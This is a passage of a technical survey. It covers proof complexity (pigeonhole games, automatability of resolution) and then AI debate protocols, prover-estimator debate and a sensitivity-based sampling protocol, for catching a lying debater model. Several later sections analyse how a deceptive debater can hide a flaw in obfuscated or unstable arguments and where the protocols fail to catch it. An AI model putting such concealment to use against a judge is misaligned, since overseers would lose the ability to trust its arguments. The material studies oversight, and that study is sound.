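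Suppose the liar claims to have put three pigeons, A, B and C, into two holes with no two in the same hole. The questioner first asks whether A is in hole 1. If the liar says yes, the questioner continues as follows.

| Liar has said | Questioner asks | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is in hole 1 | Is B in hole 2? | ask about C | ask about B and hole 1 |
| A is in hole 1, B is not in hole 2 | Is B in hole 1? | A and B share hole 1 | B has no hole |
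| A is in hole 1, B is in hole 2 | Is C in hole 1? | A and C share hole 1 | ask about C and hole 2 |
| A is in hole 1, B is in hole 2, C is not in hole 1 | Is C in hole 2? | B and C share hole 2 | C has no hole |

If the liar says that A is not in hole 1, the questioner asks whether A is in hole 2. If the liar says no again, A has no hole. If the liar says yes, the questioner uses the same table with the holes swapped. The liar loses after at most five questions.

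The formal rules require a contradiction that the judge can see from the meaning of a single "and", "or" or "not". For example, the liar may have called p true, q true, and "p and q" false. A few more questions about the clauses turn each clash in the table into such a contradiction.

The questioner's plan is a resolution refutation when read from the bottom up. The last row of the table ends in a breach of either "B is not in hole 2 or C is not in hole 2" or "C is in hole 1 or C is in hole 2". Combining these two clauses gives "B is not in hole 2 or C is in hole 1". Adding the clause that A and C do not share hole 1 gives "A is not in hole 1 or B is not in hole 2". The remaining row leads in the same way to "A is not in hole 1". The other half of the plan leads to "A is in hole 1", and combining the two gives the empty clause.

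### How many questions

With three pigeons, it is enough to ask where each one sits. In general, the questioner may ask about any formula, which can greatly reduce the number of questions needed. *Lower Bounds for Bounded Depth Frege Proofs via Buss-Pudlák Games* (Ben-Sasson and Harsha, 2003) explains that the smallest number of questions that always convicts the liar is proportional to the logarithm of the length of the shortest proof in a *Frege system*, an ordinary textbook proof system that has a fixed list of inference rules and allows any formula as a line.

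A questioner who holds a proof of a million lines can search it by bisection. The liar has to call the last line false, because it is the tautology in dispute. The questioner asks whether the first 500,000 lines are all true, and the answer shows which half to search next. After about twenty such questions, the liar has accepted every line up to some point and rejected the next one. That line follows from earlier lines by one of the rules, so the questioner can expose the contradiction with further questions, their number again proportional to the logarithm of the proof's length. Conversely, a plan that always wins within *r* questions gives a proof of length about 2 to the power *r*.

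The pigeonhole formulas have Frege proofs of polynomial length, so the number of questions needed grows only like log *n*. The liar lasts much longer if the questioner's formulas may alternate between "and" and "or" only a fixed number of times, as in *constant-depth Frege* systems. In Ben-Sasson and Harsha's strategy for this case, the liar starts with no pigeons in holes and places only a few to answer each question. If each answer places *k* pigeons, the liar survives about *n*/*k* questions, so a proof must be about 2 to the power *n*/*k* long. This reproves an earlier theorem that the pigeonhole principle has only exponentially long proofs in these systems.

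In resolution, each question is about a single variable, and the number of questions is a poor guide to proof length. A questioner can always win the pigeonhole game by asking about all *n*(*n* + 1) variables, even though every refutation is exponentially long. Pudlák later devised a version of the game that measures the length of resolution refutations. In this version, the questioner can forget answers and follows an instruction book with one page for each set of remembered answers. Each page gives the next question. Nordström and de Rezende show that a refutation of length *L* gives a winning book whose page count is proportional to *L*, so if every winning book is long, every refutation is long too.

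The liar forces a long book by secretly putting a quarter of the pigeons into randomly chosen holes before the game starts. For any other pigeon, the liar answers "no" until the questioner's record rules out half the holes for it, and then secretly gives it a free hole. Nordström and de Rezende prove that, before the liar loses, the questioner must have a lot of information about at least *n*/4 pigeons on record at once. Each page with that much detail is consistent with only a tiny share of the liar's possible random choices, so the book needs exponentially many pages.

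This strategy takes the liar little computation. Khaniki, Pich and Sokolov (2026) found in *Efficient Adversaries* that efficient liars underlie several of the main lower bounds in the field. One of these bounds concerns 2 to the power *n*^(1/5) pigeons and only *n* holes. The liar's computation is polynomial in the number of pigeons. If the questioner follows any fixed resolution refutation of up to 2 to the power Ω(*n*^(1/4)) lines, this liar has at least a 90 per cent chance of staying consistent.

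They also proved a result in the questioner's favour for *extended Frege*, which adds abbreviations to a Frege system. Here the liar claims that circuits with *n*² gates can decide whether any formula of length *n* is satisfiable. If no polynomial-size circuits can decide satisfiability, then for every efficient liar, some refutation of length polynomial in that of the disputed formula exposes the liar almost half the time. The idea is to make the liar use the claimed circuit. An efficient liar who always gave consistent answers would provide a fast way to decide satisfiability, which the assumption rules out.

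These theorems measure the number of questions or pages, and some also measure the liar's work, but none measures the work of choosing good questions. A questioner who has a proof can read the questions off it, but one who knows only that twenty questions would be enough still has to work out which twenty to ask.

### How hard the search is

Cook and Reckhow noted that if P equals NP, an algorithm could decide in time polynomial in *n* whether a proposition of set theory has a proof of length *n* or less. Few theorists expect such an algorithm to exist. In a weak system like resolution, a long search is sometimes unavoidable simply because the proofs are long, so a fair measure of how hard proofs are to find has to allow for their length.

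Bonet, Pitassi and Raz introduced the usual measure, automatability. *The Proof Analysis Problem* (2025) defines a proof system as *automatable* if some algorithm finds a proof of every tautology in time polynomial in the length of the tautology plus the length of its shortest proof. Haken's theorem does not rule out automatability for resolution, because the time limit grows with the length of the shortest proof. If the shortest refutation of a formula has 2¹⁰⁰ lines, the algorithm is allowed at least 2¹⁰⁰ steps.

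The early evidence against automatability came from cryptography. Atserias and Müller credit Krajíček and Pudlák with showing that extended Frege is not automatable if RSA encryption is secure against polynomial-size circuits. To see why, suppose someone encrypts a secret number by raising it to the fifth power and sending the remainder after dividing by 8051. An eavesdropper sees 3388 and wants to know whether the secret number is even.

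The eavesdropper runs a search algorithm to look for a proof that 3388 does not come from any odd number. The secret number is 10, so this is true, and extended Frege has a short proof of it, which names 10 and shows that no other number gives the same remainder. If the secret number had been odd, the statement would have been false and would have had no proof. An algorithm that automates extended Frege finds the short proof within a known time limit if the number is even, so if the limit passes without a proof, the eavesdropper knows the number is odd. With a 617-digit key, this is enough to break RSA, because someone who can always learn whether the secret number is even can work out the whole number.

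Bonet and colleagues proved similar results for Frege and constant-depth Frege systems, assuming that Diffie–Hellman key exchange is secure. For constant-depth systems, it must be secure even against subexponential-size circuits. All these results depend on the security of the underlying cryptography.

The method cannot work for resolution, because a short resolution proof that two conditions exclude each other yields a small circuit that tells them apart. A short resolution proof that no encrypted number could be both even and odd would therefore break RSA even without a search algorithm.

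### Why automating resolution is NP-hard

Atserias and Müller proved in 2019 that resolution is not automatable unless P equals NP. The assumption that P differs from NP is necessary, because if they were equal, an algorithm could find short refutations quickly.

Their proof applies resolution to claims about resolution. For a list of clauses *F*, they define another list, REF(*F*, *s*), which expresses the claim that *F* has a refutation of *s* lines. Its variables describe the supposed refutation, including which literals each line contains and which earlier lines it is derived from.

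If *F* is satisfiable, it has no refutation, so REF(*F*, *s*) is false, and anyone who knows a satisfying assignment can easily refute REF(*F*, *s*). For example, if we drop line 5 from the five clauses above, the other four hold when x is false and y, z and w are true. Under a satisfying assignment, each given clause contains a true literal. When two clauses that each contain a true literal combine, the result also contains one, because the variable that drops out can have made only one of them true. The empty clause contains no literals, so no sequence of correct steps can reach it. Written out for *m* clauses with *n* variables, this argument has length at most about (*snm*)², which is polynomial.

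If *F* is unsatisfiable, there is no satisfying assignment to guide the argument. A refutation of REF(*F*, *s*) would then have to prove that every refutation of *F* is longer than *s* lines, and in theorists' experience such lower bounds are hard to prove. Atserias and Müller could not show that REF itself requires long refutations, so they used a harder version, in which some lines of the supposed refutation may be inactive and need not obey any rules. With *s* = 13*n*², they proved that any refutation of this version has more than 2^(2*n*/5) lines once *n* is large enough. If *F* does have a refutation of the stated length, the formula is satisfiable and has no refutation at all.

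An algorithm that automates resolution could use this gap to decide whether a given 3-SAT formula *F* is satisfiable, which is an NP-complete problem. It would build the formula about *F* and search for a refutation of that formula within a fixed polynomial time limit. The search would succeed exactly when *F* is satisfiable, because only then does a short refutation exist.

The gap is large enough to rule out much slower algorithms too. Resolution is not automatable in quasi-polynomial time, such as *n* to the power log *n*, unless all of NP is solvable in quasi-polynomial time. A similar statement holds for running times of 2 to the power *n*^(o(1)), where the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed root of *n*. Neither statement assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Claims to have refuted that hypothesis do not affect them, because an algorithm can refute it and still be far slower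 than these running times.

In this construction, finding the short proof is nearly the same task as finding a satisfying assignment. Arteche, Atserias and two colleagues showed in 2025 that a polynomial-time algorithm can extract a satisfying assignment from any short refutation of REF(*F*, *s*) when *F* is satisfiable. In *The Proof Analysis Problem for Constant-Depth Frege*, Arteche, de Rezende and colleagues (2026) gave a version that examines all the lines of the refutation in parallel, and proved that the assignment can always be recovered from at least one of them. Someone who built *F* around a chosen assignment can therefore write the short proof at once, while anyone else who finds it has also solved *F*.

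### Stronger and weaker systems

Theorists soon adapted the method to other weak systems, including cutting planes, which uses linear inequalities between whole numbers. The method is hard to extend to stronger systems. Arteche and colleagues report that, for constant-depth Frege, it is still unknown whether finding short proofs is NP-hard when the formulas are lists of clauses.

The existing method relies on the fact that, in resolution, a short refutation of REF(*F*, *s*) is a sign that *F* is satisfiable. A stronger system may have short proofs of true lower bounds on resolution, so a short refutation no longer shows whether *F* is satisfiable. Arteche and colleagues proved that, for systems at least as strong as depth-2 Frege, deciding whether *F* is satisfiable from such a proof is itself NP-hard under quasi-polynomial-time reductions. The method might still work with formulas about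 proofs in a system stronger than resolution.

| System | Shortest proofs of the pigeonhole principle | Evidence on finding short proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Tree-like resolution | exponential | a quasi-polynomial algorithm exists |
| Resolution | exponential | NP-hard |
| Constant-depth Frege | exponential | hard if Diffie–Hellman resists subexponential circuits |
| Frege | polynomial | hard if Diffie–Hellman is secure |
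| Extended Frege | polynomial | hard if RSA is secure |

In *tree-like* resolution, each derived clause can be used in only one later step, so a clause used twice must be derived twice. Tree-like refutations correspond to complete plans of questions, like the plan for three pigeons. Pudlák and Impagliazzo devised a game for them, and according to *A game characterisation of tree-like Q-Resolution size*, a later asymmetric version characterises the size of the smallest refutation.

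Beame and Pitassi observed that an algorithm can find tree-like refutations in quasi-polynomial time. The opening question of a plan splits it into two parts, one for each answer, and the smaller part has at most half the endings. The right opening question isn't known in advance, so the algorithm tries each variable with each answer and searches for a plan of at most half the size. Once it finds one, it keeps that variable as the opening question and searches for a plan for the other answer. If the smallest plan has *s* endings, the size can halve only about log *s* times, so for *n* variables the search takes *n* to a power proportional to log *s*. For 100 variables and a thousand endings, that is about 10²⁰ steps if the constant of proportionality is 1.

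Two results suggest that no polynomial-time algorithm can do the same. Alekhnovich and Razborov derived theirs from an assumption in *parameterized complexity*, which studies how a problem's difficulty depends on a chosen feature of the input. Mertz and colleagues showed that, if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, even tree-like resolution cannot be automated in time *n* to the power (log log *n*)^0.14. Their argument fails if the claimed refutations of that hypothesis are correct.

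For general resolution, the best method that Atserias and Müller describe runs in time *n* raised to a power proportional to √(*n* log *s*), where *n* is the number of variables and *s* is the length of the shortest refutation. This is faster than trying all assignments when a fairly short refutation exists, but it is still far from polynomial time.

A searcher may also accept a proof in a different system. *The Proof Analysis Problem* calls a proof system *weakly automatable* if its proofs can be efficiently translated into proofs in some automatable system that are at most polynomially longer. Nobody has shown, under a standard assumption, that resolution is not weakly automatable. If it is, there is a polynomial-time algorithm for *parity games*, a family of two-player games on graphs, but such an algorithm may well exist, since a quasi-polynomial one is already known.

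### What changes with an opponent

A written proof has to rule out every possible assignment, but a debater only has to refute the one the opponent claims to have. In the pigeonhole game with 100 holes, the honest side can ask for all 10,100 values and check them until it finds two pigeons sharing a hole or a pigeon without one. A resolution refutation of the same claim would be exponentially long by Haken's bound, so the bound is a poor guide to how much work the honest side has to do when the liar must commit to an assignment and answer every question about it.

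The formulas of Atserias and Müller become easy in the same way. Suppose *F* is satisfiable and a liar claims that it has a refutation of 13*n*² lines. The honest side can demand the refutation, check it line by line, and show the judge a step that breaks the rules. This takes polynomial time and does not require a satisfying assignment. The honest side would need one to write a short resolution proof that no refutation exists.

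The honest side faces the search problem again when it claims that a proof exists. If *F* has a short refutation and the judge wants to see it, the honest side must do the search that Atserias and Müller proved NP-hard. The honest side also faces a search problem when the liar doesn't claim to have any particular object. Alice's argument that RSA-2048 is prime consists of claims that intervals contain no factors, so Bob cannot defeat her by asking her to produce an object.

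NP-hardness also concerns only the worst case. It rules out an algorithm that is fast on every formula, but not one that is fast on nearly all the formulas people care about. The cryptographic results are stronger evidence of difficulty outside the worst case, because RSA is useful only if randomly chosen keys are hard to break. But those results concern formulas about encrypted messages, and an argument about a medical trial or a contract may be very different.

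Debaters are not tied to one formal system either. If the judge accepts abbreviations or counting arguments, some claims that have no short resolution proof do have short proofs. These may still be hard to find, since extended Frege has the shortest proofs in the table and still seems hard to search. For arguments in ordinary language, nobody has defined the shortest proof precisely enough to support a theorem of this kind.

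Automatability compares the time a search takes with the length of the shortest proof, not with the liar's effort. A proof system can be hard for both sides to search. Khaniki and colleagues point out that a fast search algorithm would also give the liar a nearly optimal strategy. Before answering each question, the liar could check whether the formula has a short derivation from formulas the liar has already called true, and so avoid the contradictions that a questioner could find quickly.

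## Debate protocols that do not require finding the flaw

Bob loses the debate about RSA-2048 because he has to say which of Alice's thousand subclaims is false. Under two newer protocols, he can win without knowing which one is false. In the first, he states how likely each subclaim is to be true, and in the second, he picks subclaims at random. As a result, both protocols reject some true arguments.

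### Estimates instead of accusations

In June 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed *prover-estimator debate*. Alice, the prover, still splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each one is to be true, and Alice then has to show that one of his figures is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare Bob to a code reviewer who may be unable to find the bug in a long, tangled function but still has good reason to doubt that it works.

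This kind of doubt is enough to defeat the argument about RSA-2048. Bob gives each of the thousand intervals a 99.9 per cent chance of containing no factor. Alice must pick an interval and say whether his figure is too high or too low. Suppose the judge could then look up the truth. If Alice says "too low", she gains 0.001, the size of Bob's error, 999 times out of 1,000, and loses 0.999 the other time. Her average gain is zero, and it is also zero if she says "too high". She can gain on average only if she knows more than Bob about where the factor is.

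The full protocol repeats this over several levels. At the start, Alice answers the question "yes" or "no", and Bob states the probability that the answer is "yes". A trusted source of randomness draws an answer with Bob's probability, and Alice earns a small reward if it matches hers. Each round then has five steps:

1. Alice says whether Bob's figure for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
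2. She splits the claim into *q* subclaims.
3. Bob goes through the subclaims in order and states the probability that each is true. The random source draws an answer for each one before he moves to the next, and his later figures may depend on these draws. This lets him say that exactly one subclaim is false without saying which.
4. A fixed rule combines the drawn answers into a verdict on the current claim, which counts as 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it comes out false. If Alice said "too low", she receives the verdict minus Bob's figure. If she said "too high", she receives Bob's figure minus the verdict. Bob loses whatever she gains.
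5. Alice picks one subclaim, and Bob has to defend his figure for it in the next round.

In the last round, the judge decides directly whether the remaining claim is true, and that decision replaces the drawn verdict. This tests whether Bob's figures agree with human judgment, after the earlier rounds have tested whether they agree with one another.

### Growing stakes and stable arguments

The rewards grow each round, by a factor of 8/ε in the 2025 version, where ε is how much error in a probability the protocol tolerates. If ε is 0.1, each round's reward is 80 times the previous one. The last round's reward is at most 1, so the reward in the round before it is at most 1/80, and the one before that is at most 1/6,400.

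Growing stakes protect an honest Alice. Suppose the true answer is "yes" and Bob puts its probability at 20 per cent. Alice says "too low" and splits the claim. If Bob keeps his figures for the subclaims consistent with his 20 per cent, at least one must be far from the truth, and Alice moves to the worst one. If he switches to accurate figures, the drawn verdict will usually be "true", and Alice collects her reward. If he never switches, the judge exposes him in the last round. In the round where Bob's error is exposed, Alice gains on average at least 0.05 of that round's stake, while she can have lost at most about 0.013 of it in all earlier rounds together.

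This reasoning assumes that if Bob misjudges each subclaim only slightly, he cannot misjudge the main claim badly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument *stable* if small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims change its conclusion only slightly. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives the example that if Bob believes each subclaim with 90 per cent probability, he should believe the main claim with, say, 95 per cent.

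An argument that needs all of its thousand subclaims to hold is unstable. Even if every subclaim is true, Bob can insist that exactly one is false and give each a 0.999 probability of being true. Each probability is off by only 0.001, but together they are consistent with his position that the conclusion is certainly false. An honest Alice can gain about 0.001 from this error, or about 0.000001 if Bob uses the same strategy one level down. A lying Alice, who has one false subclaim and doesn't know which, gains nothing on average. The judge would need a very large number of debates to tell the honest Alice from the lying one.

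Brown-Cohen and colleagues reported in a July 2026 revision that the main theorem of the 2025 preprint contained an error, which three new co-authors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, had found and fixed. The definition of stability is now based on small changes in each subclaim's overall probability, rather than in its probability given the answers to the earlier subclaims.

These definitions differ when errors are correlated. Suppose a conclusion is true exactly when at least 50 of 99 subclaims are true. All 99 are true, and Bob gives each one a 90 per cent chance. If he treats the subclaims as independent, the conclusion is still practically certain. But he could instead assume there is about a 20 per cent chance that a random group of 50 subclaims is false together. Each subclaim would still have about a 90 per cent chance of being true, but the conclusion would have about a 20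 per cent chance of being false.

### What the theorem promises

Theorem 6.1 of the 2025 preprint covers questions of length *n* for which a complete argument that people could check has length *n*ᶜ. Its two halves are as follows:

- **Completeness.** Suppose Alice has a stable decomposition and can correctly answer every question that comes up in it. Then an honest Alice earns at least (1 − ε)/*n* on average, even against a Bob with unlimited computing power.
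- **Soundness.** For every strategy of Alice's, some strategy of Bob's limits her average reward to the share of questions she answers correctly, divided by *n*, plus a small amount η. Bob's strategy is a circuit whose size is proportional to *q* · 2^(2*q*) · *n* · *d*²/η², where *d* is the number of levels, and each gate may consult Alice's strategy.

If Alice always lies, she therefore earns at most η, and she earns more by being honest if Bob makes η smaller than (1 − ε)/*n*. Only the completeness half assumes stability, so the guarantee against a lying Alice does not depend on the definition that needed correcting. The corrected theorem may have different bounds.

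The soundness proof constructs a Bob whose probabilities Alice cannot tell from the truth. He starts by giving the same probability to each of the 2^*q* patterns of answers to *q* subclaims. If some test built from Alice's strategy can distinguish his probabilities from the true answers by more than a small amount δ, he shifts them in the direction that removes the difference. A theorem about this method, called online gradient descent, shows that he needs no more corrections after a number of steps proportional to 2^*q*/δ².

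Alice's choice of a subclaim and of "too high" or "too low" is itself such a test. Once Bob has finished correcting, she gains at most about 2δ per round from these choices. Bob's figures may still be far from the truth for particular subclaims, because they only have to look right to Alice. In the RSA-2048 debate, Bob's figure of 99.9 per cent is wrong for the interval that contains the factor, but Alice cannot exploit this.

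Nobody can run the correction procedure in practice, because each step requires the true answers, which may take exponential time to compute. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob of limited size exists, so training would have to find him in some other way.

Bob is also larger than "comparable effort" suggests. The theorem treats *q* as a constant because *q* does not grow with *n*, but *q* is proportional to *c*(8/ε)ᶜ. By a companion theorem, Alice answers more than 1 − 4ε of the questions correctly at equilibrium, which is 60 per cent if ε is 0.1. With that ε, a complete argument of length *n*² and a constant of proportionality of 1, *q* is 12,800, and the factor 2^(2*q*) in Bob's size has more than 7,700 digits. No computer could run a Bob of that size. The theorem therefore shows how his effort grows with *n*, but it doesn't give a practical estimate of the effort he needs.

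Prover-estimator debate provably gives a stronger training signal than random checking. If Bob picked subclaims at random, he would expose a single hidden flaw in about one debate out of *n*ᶜ. In prover-estimator debate, the gap between the rewards for honesty and lying is about 1/*n*, so a number of debates proportional to *n* is enough to detect it. For *n* = 1,000 and *c* = 2, that is a thousand debates instead of a million, ignoring constant factors.

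Bob also has to know what Alice knows. A commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what happens if Alice can see where the flaw is and Bob cannot. Irving answered that the theorem models two debaters with the same heuristics, such as two copies of one language model, which is why Bob's circuit is allowed to consult Alice's strategy. He expects the guarantee to fail if Alice is a much stronger model, because she could choose arguments that she can navigate but Bob cannot.

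### Measuring how well errors can hide

In 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol. Bob again picks the subclaim for the next round, but at random, with probabilities he computes from the structure of Alice's argument.

One example is a claim about a statistical method that people would accept if most of the published papers on the subject were correct and supported it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 of them support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers really support it, so Alice must be wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random, without reading any of them first, and have at least a 17/66 chance, or about 26 per cent, of picking one she is wrong about.

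To extend this to other kinds of argument, call a set of subclaims *sensitive* if reversing Alice's answers to all of them would reverse the conclusion. Bob gives each subclaim a weight *t*ᵢ of zero or more, so that the weights in every sensitive set add up to at least 1. The *sensitivity* *s* of Alice's argument is the smallest total weight that makes this possible:

*s* = min Σ *t*ᵢ, subject to *t*ᵢ ≥ 0 for every *i*, and Σ *t*ᵢ over *B* ≥ 1 for every sensitive set *B*

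This is a linear program, a problem of minimising a sum under linear constraints. In the example, every sensitive set contains at least 17 of the 66 papers. Giving each of the 66 a weight of 1/17 and the other 33 a weight of 0 satisfies all the constraints, and the weights total 66/17, or about 3.9.

A second linear program shows that no smaller total is possible. It assigns weights to the sensitive sets instead and maximizes their total, with the constraint that the sets containing any one subclaim have a combined weight of at most 1. Suppose we spread weight evenly over all groups of 17 papers from the 66 until the groups containing each paper have a combined weight of 1. Adding these combined weights over all 66 papers gives 66, and this sum counts each group's weight 17 times, so the total weight is again 66/17. Any total in the first program is at least as large as any total in the second,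 so 66/17 is optimal for both.

Theorists call this quantity fractional block sensitivity. *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes the first program as hitting every sensitive set and the second as packing the sets together. Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan (2013) note in *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures* that the two always have the same optimum, which lies between two simpler measures. The lower measure is the largest number of sensitive sets that do not overlap. It is 3 here, because 66 papers contain at most three separate groups of 17. The upper measure is the number of subclaims a judge would have to confirm to be certain of the conclusion, which is 50.

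A judge who accepts some chance of missing an error can therefore check far fewer papers than one who wants certainty. Scott Aaronson introduced a measure of the expected number of queries that a checker who chooses at random needs to verify a claimed answer. *Rational degree is polynomially related to degree* (2026) relates this measure to fractional block sensitivity.

### Catching a lie by sampling

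The protocol fixes a limit *s* on sensitivity and a rule for combining answers, such as a majority vote. At each of *d* levels, it works as follows:

1. Alice splits the current claim into *q* subclaims and answers each one. If the rule does not turn these answers into the conclusion she is defending, she loses.
2. Bob computes the sensitivity of her argument. If it is above the limit, she loses.
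3. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim with probability equal to its weight divided by the total weight, and the debate moves to that subclaim.

After the last level, a person answers the remaining claim, and Alice wins if she gave the same answer.

To see why this catches a liar, suppose Alice's current claim is false, and let *B* be the set of subclaims she answered wrongly. The rule produces her false conclusion from her answers and the correct conclusion from the correct answers. Reversing her answers in *B* therefore reverses the conclusion, so *B* is sensitive and its weights add up to at least 1. The total weight is at most *s*, so Bob picks a subclaim from *B* with probability at least 1/*s*, in which case Alice has to defend another false claim at the next level. Over *d* levels, the chance that she ends with a false claim in front of the judge, or breaks a rule on the way, is at least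 1/*s*ᵈ.

Suppose each paper's support for the claim depends on 99 pieces of evidence, each of these depends on 99 more, and Alice always claims that 66 of each 99 are favourable. The full argument has 99³ = 970,299 pieces of evidence at the lowest level. A single run catches a lying Alice with probability at least (17/66)³, or about 1.7 per cent. After about 270 runs, the chance of having caught her is at least 99 per cent. An honest Alice never loses a run, so one loss is enough to reject her claim.

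The number of runs depends heavily on how much error Alice's argument can tolerate. The next table gives the number of runs for three levels of tolerance.

| What Alice claims at each level | Fewest false subclaims if she is lying | *s* | Runs for a 99 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 of 99 support, 50 needed | 50 | 2.0 | 34 |
| 66 of 99 support, 50 needed | 17 | 3.9 | about 270 |
| 60 of 99 support, 50 needed | 11 | 5.5 | about 750 |
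| 50 of 99 support, 50 needed | 1 | 50 | about 576,000 |
| 99 of 99 support, all needed | 1 | 99 | about 4.5 million |

If Alice claims exactly 50 supporting papers, a single false one is enough to overturn the conclusion, and Bob can do no better than pick among all 50. The last row is a plain "and", which requires every subclaim to hold, as in an ordinary proof. Sampling would then take more runs than there are entries to check, so Bob might as well check them all. Grouping the steps differently doesn't help, because splitting a hundred steps into ten groups of ten gives two levels with *s* = 10, and 10² is again 100.

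When a decomposition with low sensitivity exists, the honest side has little to do in each run. If Alice can find the decomposition and knows the answers, she answers 99 questions at each of three levels, or 297 in all. Bob computes the weights without knowing whether any subclaim is true. Computing them can be hard, since even the 66 papers have more than 10¹⁵ groups of 17, but a majority vote treats all the papers alike, so Bob needs only one division.

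In doubly-efficient debate, a person would answer at most one question about the same tree, but Alice would have to write out all 970,299 entries. Here she writes a few hundred at a time, but people answer about 270 questions.

### Why queries alone cannot do better

Li and colleagues also proved that no other protocol can do much better if it learns about human judgment only by asking questions. To make their lower bound as strong as possible, they combine an honest Bob and the judge into a single checker with unlimited computing power. The checker sees Alice's entire decomposition and can choose each question based on earlier answers.

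The construction starts with a true claim for which 66 of 99 subclaims hold at each of three levels. It picks 17 of the 66 true subclaims at the top at random and makes each one false by picking 17 of the 66 below it, and so on down. At the bottom, this reverses 4,913 of the 287,496 answers that support the claim, which makes the claim false. The checker doesn't know which answers were changed, so each question it asks has at most a 1-in-58.5 chance of finding one. Until it does, every answer it sees is the same as when the claim was true.

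The general theorem applies when every step of the decomposition has sensitivity at least *s* at the true answers. For any checker that asks *m* questions, some change to the human answers reverses the conclusion but alters the checker's probability of accepting by at most *m*/*s*ᵈ. A checker that is right 99 per cent of the time in both situations must therefore ask at least 0.98 · *s*ᵈ questions, which is 58 in the example. The sampling protocol asks about 270, which is close to the best possible for this decomposition, and this is why Li and colleagues call it instance-optimal.

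The proof uses the weights from the second optimisation problem to choose a sensitive set at random, with probability proportional to its weight. Each bottom entry then belongs to the chosen set with probability at most 1 divided by the sensitivity of the whole tree, so the checker is unlikely to ask about the set, however it spreads its questions. The sensitivity of a tree is at least the product of the sensitivities along its levels, which gives *s*ᵈ. Li and colleagues point out that the composition results of Gilmer and colleagues already imply a bound of this size.

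The bound assumes that all the questions at the bottom are different. If all 99 parts of an "and" came down to the same question, one answer would settle them all. The bound also treats human judgment as a black box, which rules out methods such as sum-check. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could adapt those methods to human judgment, because that would require reading the code that implements human judgment.

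### Two kinds of guarantee

Both protocols reward the same kind of argument, since Li and colleagues treat stability in prover-estimator debate as equivalent to low sensitivity. In the example with 99 true subclaims, *s* is 99/50, or 1.98. If Bob's figures are each off by 10 percentage points, he can shift the conclusion by at most 1.98 times 10, or 19.8 points. He reached that limit, about one failure in five, by making the errors coincide.

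The guarantees against a liar are quite different, however.

| | Prover-estimator debate | Sensitivity protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the next subclaim | Alice | Bob, at random |
| What an honest Bob does | estimates probabilities | computes weights and samples |
| Where the guarantee holds | on average over questions | on every question |
| Bob's winning strategy | depends on Alice's | the same against every Alice |
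| Lying Alice's computing power | Bob must keep pace with it | unlimited |

An average-case guarantee allows Alice's lies to go unpunished if they are rare. With *n* = 1,000, lying on one question in a hundred lowers the bound on her reward only from 0.001 to 0.00099, ignoring η. A good average offers little protection if those lies concern the most dangerous questions. The sensitivity protocol guarantees the same minimum chance of catching each lie, although that chance may be small in a single run.

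The other difference is the order in which the players choose their strategies. Prover-estimator debate has a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds to it. Alice has to lead because the proof constructs Bob's strategy from hers. In the sensitivity protocol, honesty is a dominant strategy for both sides, so neither has to adapt to the other.

This matters for training because both debaters keep changing. For prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update of Alice, so that she always faces close to his best reply. Li and colleagues expect dominant strategies to be much easier to train. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports that small language models did not learn the behaviour predicted for prover-estimator debate, but it does not treat this as refuting the theory.

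Neither protocol corrects mistakes in the human judgments themselves. Another commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what would happen if people consistently rated claims with a positive tone as more probable. Irving replied that debate is a faster way of evaluating a very large computation made of human judgments. If such a bias would make the full computation give a wrong answer, debate will give a wrong answer too.

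### True arguments that lose

An honest Alice with a true but delicate argument loses in both protocols. If exactly 50 of the 99 papers support a claim, the claim is true, but the sensitivity limit stops her from defending it this way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say their protocol has to reject such arguments because it cannot distinguish the true ones from the false.

Beth Barnes, who described obfuscated arguments in 2020, made this her main objection in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. She was impressed by the technical work but did not think it should change people's views much on whether obfuscation is a problem. As she understood it, the stability condition excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, including any proof that needs every step to be correct. She did not think the protocol solved the examples in her original post.

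Jacob Pfau replied that the result should significantly change the views of people who had not realised that obfuscation threatens only completeness. Barnes answered that she had always seen it that way. A judge can get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, and the difficulty is accepting the honest arguments that look the same. The new protocols accept some arguments that such a judge would ignore, namely long ones that leave enough room for error, but her description still holds for delicate arguments.

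One reply is that Alice needs only one stable argument. If a claim has many delicate arguments and one stable one, training should lead her to use the stable one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that people are right to distrust a conclusion that depends on many vague judgments all being correct. Researchers who combine the results of many studies, for example, often leave out one study at a time to see whether the conclusion changes. This reasoning is a good basis for rejecting a claim that rests on 50 papers out of 99, but it is less persuasive for a mathematical proof, where every step is supposed to matter and a competent reader can check each one.

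Brown-Cohen and Irving make arguments stable mainly by using independent evidence. If several independent pieces of evidence support each human judgment, Alice can replace the judgment with a majority vote over them. The 2025 preprint repeats this voting at every level, following von Neumann's method of building reliable circuits from unreliable parts. The number of pieces needed grows exponentially with the number of levels. If ε is 0.1 and the complete argument has length *n*², the formula in the proof requires thousands of pieces per judgment with only two levels.

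Someone also has to know that the evidence is independent. Three papers that use the same data set may all be wrong for the same reason, and asking people about each paper separately would not reveal this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the judge needs further knowledge of how the evidence arose, but leave open how to obtain it.

Voting on each step does not make a chain of steps less sensitive in the sense of Li and colleagues. Suppose a conclusion needs ten steps to hold, so that *s* is 10. If Alice supports each step with 99 papers, all of them favourable, and takes a majority vote within each step, the sensitivity rises to 10 × 99/50, or 19.8. A liar can still hide the error in any one of the ten steps, and now only about half of that step's papers need to be false. The proof in the preprint avoided this problem because the original definition of stability did not allow errors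 to coincide in this way. Independent evidence lowers the sensitivity if it provides many separate routes to the conclusion itself, as in the example of the 66 papers, but not if the only route has ten necessary steps.

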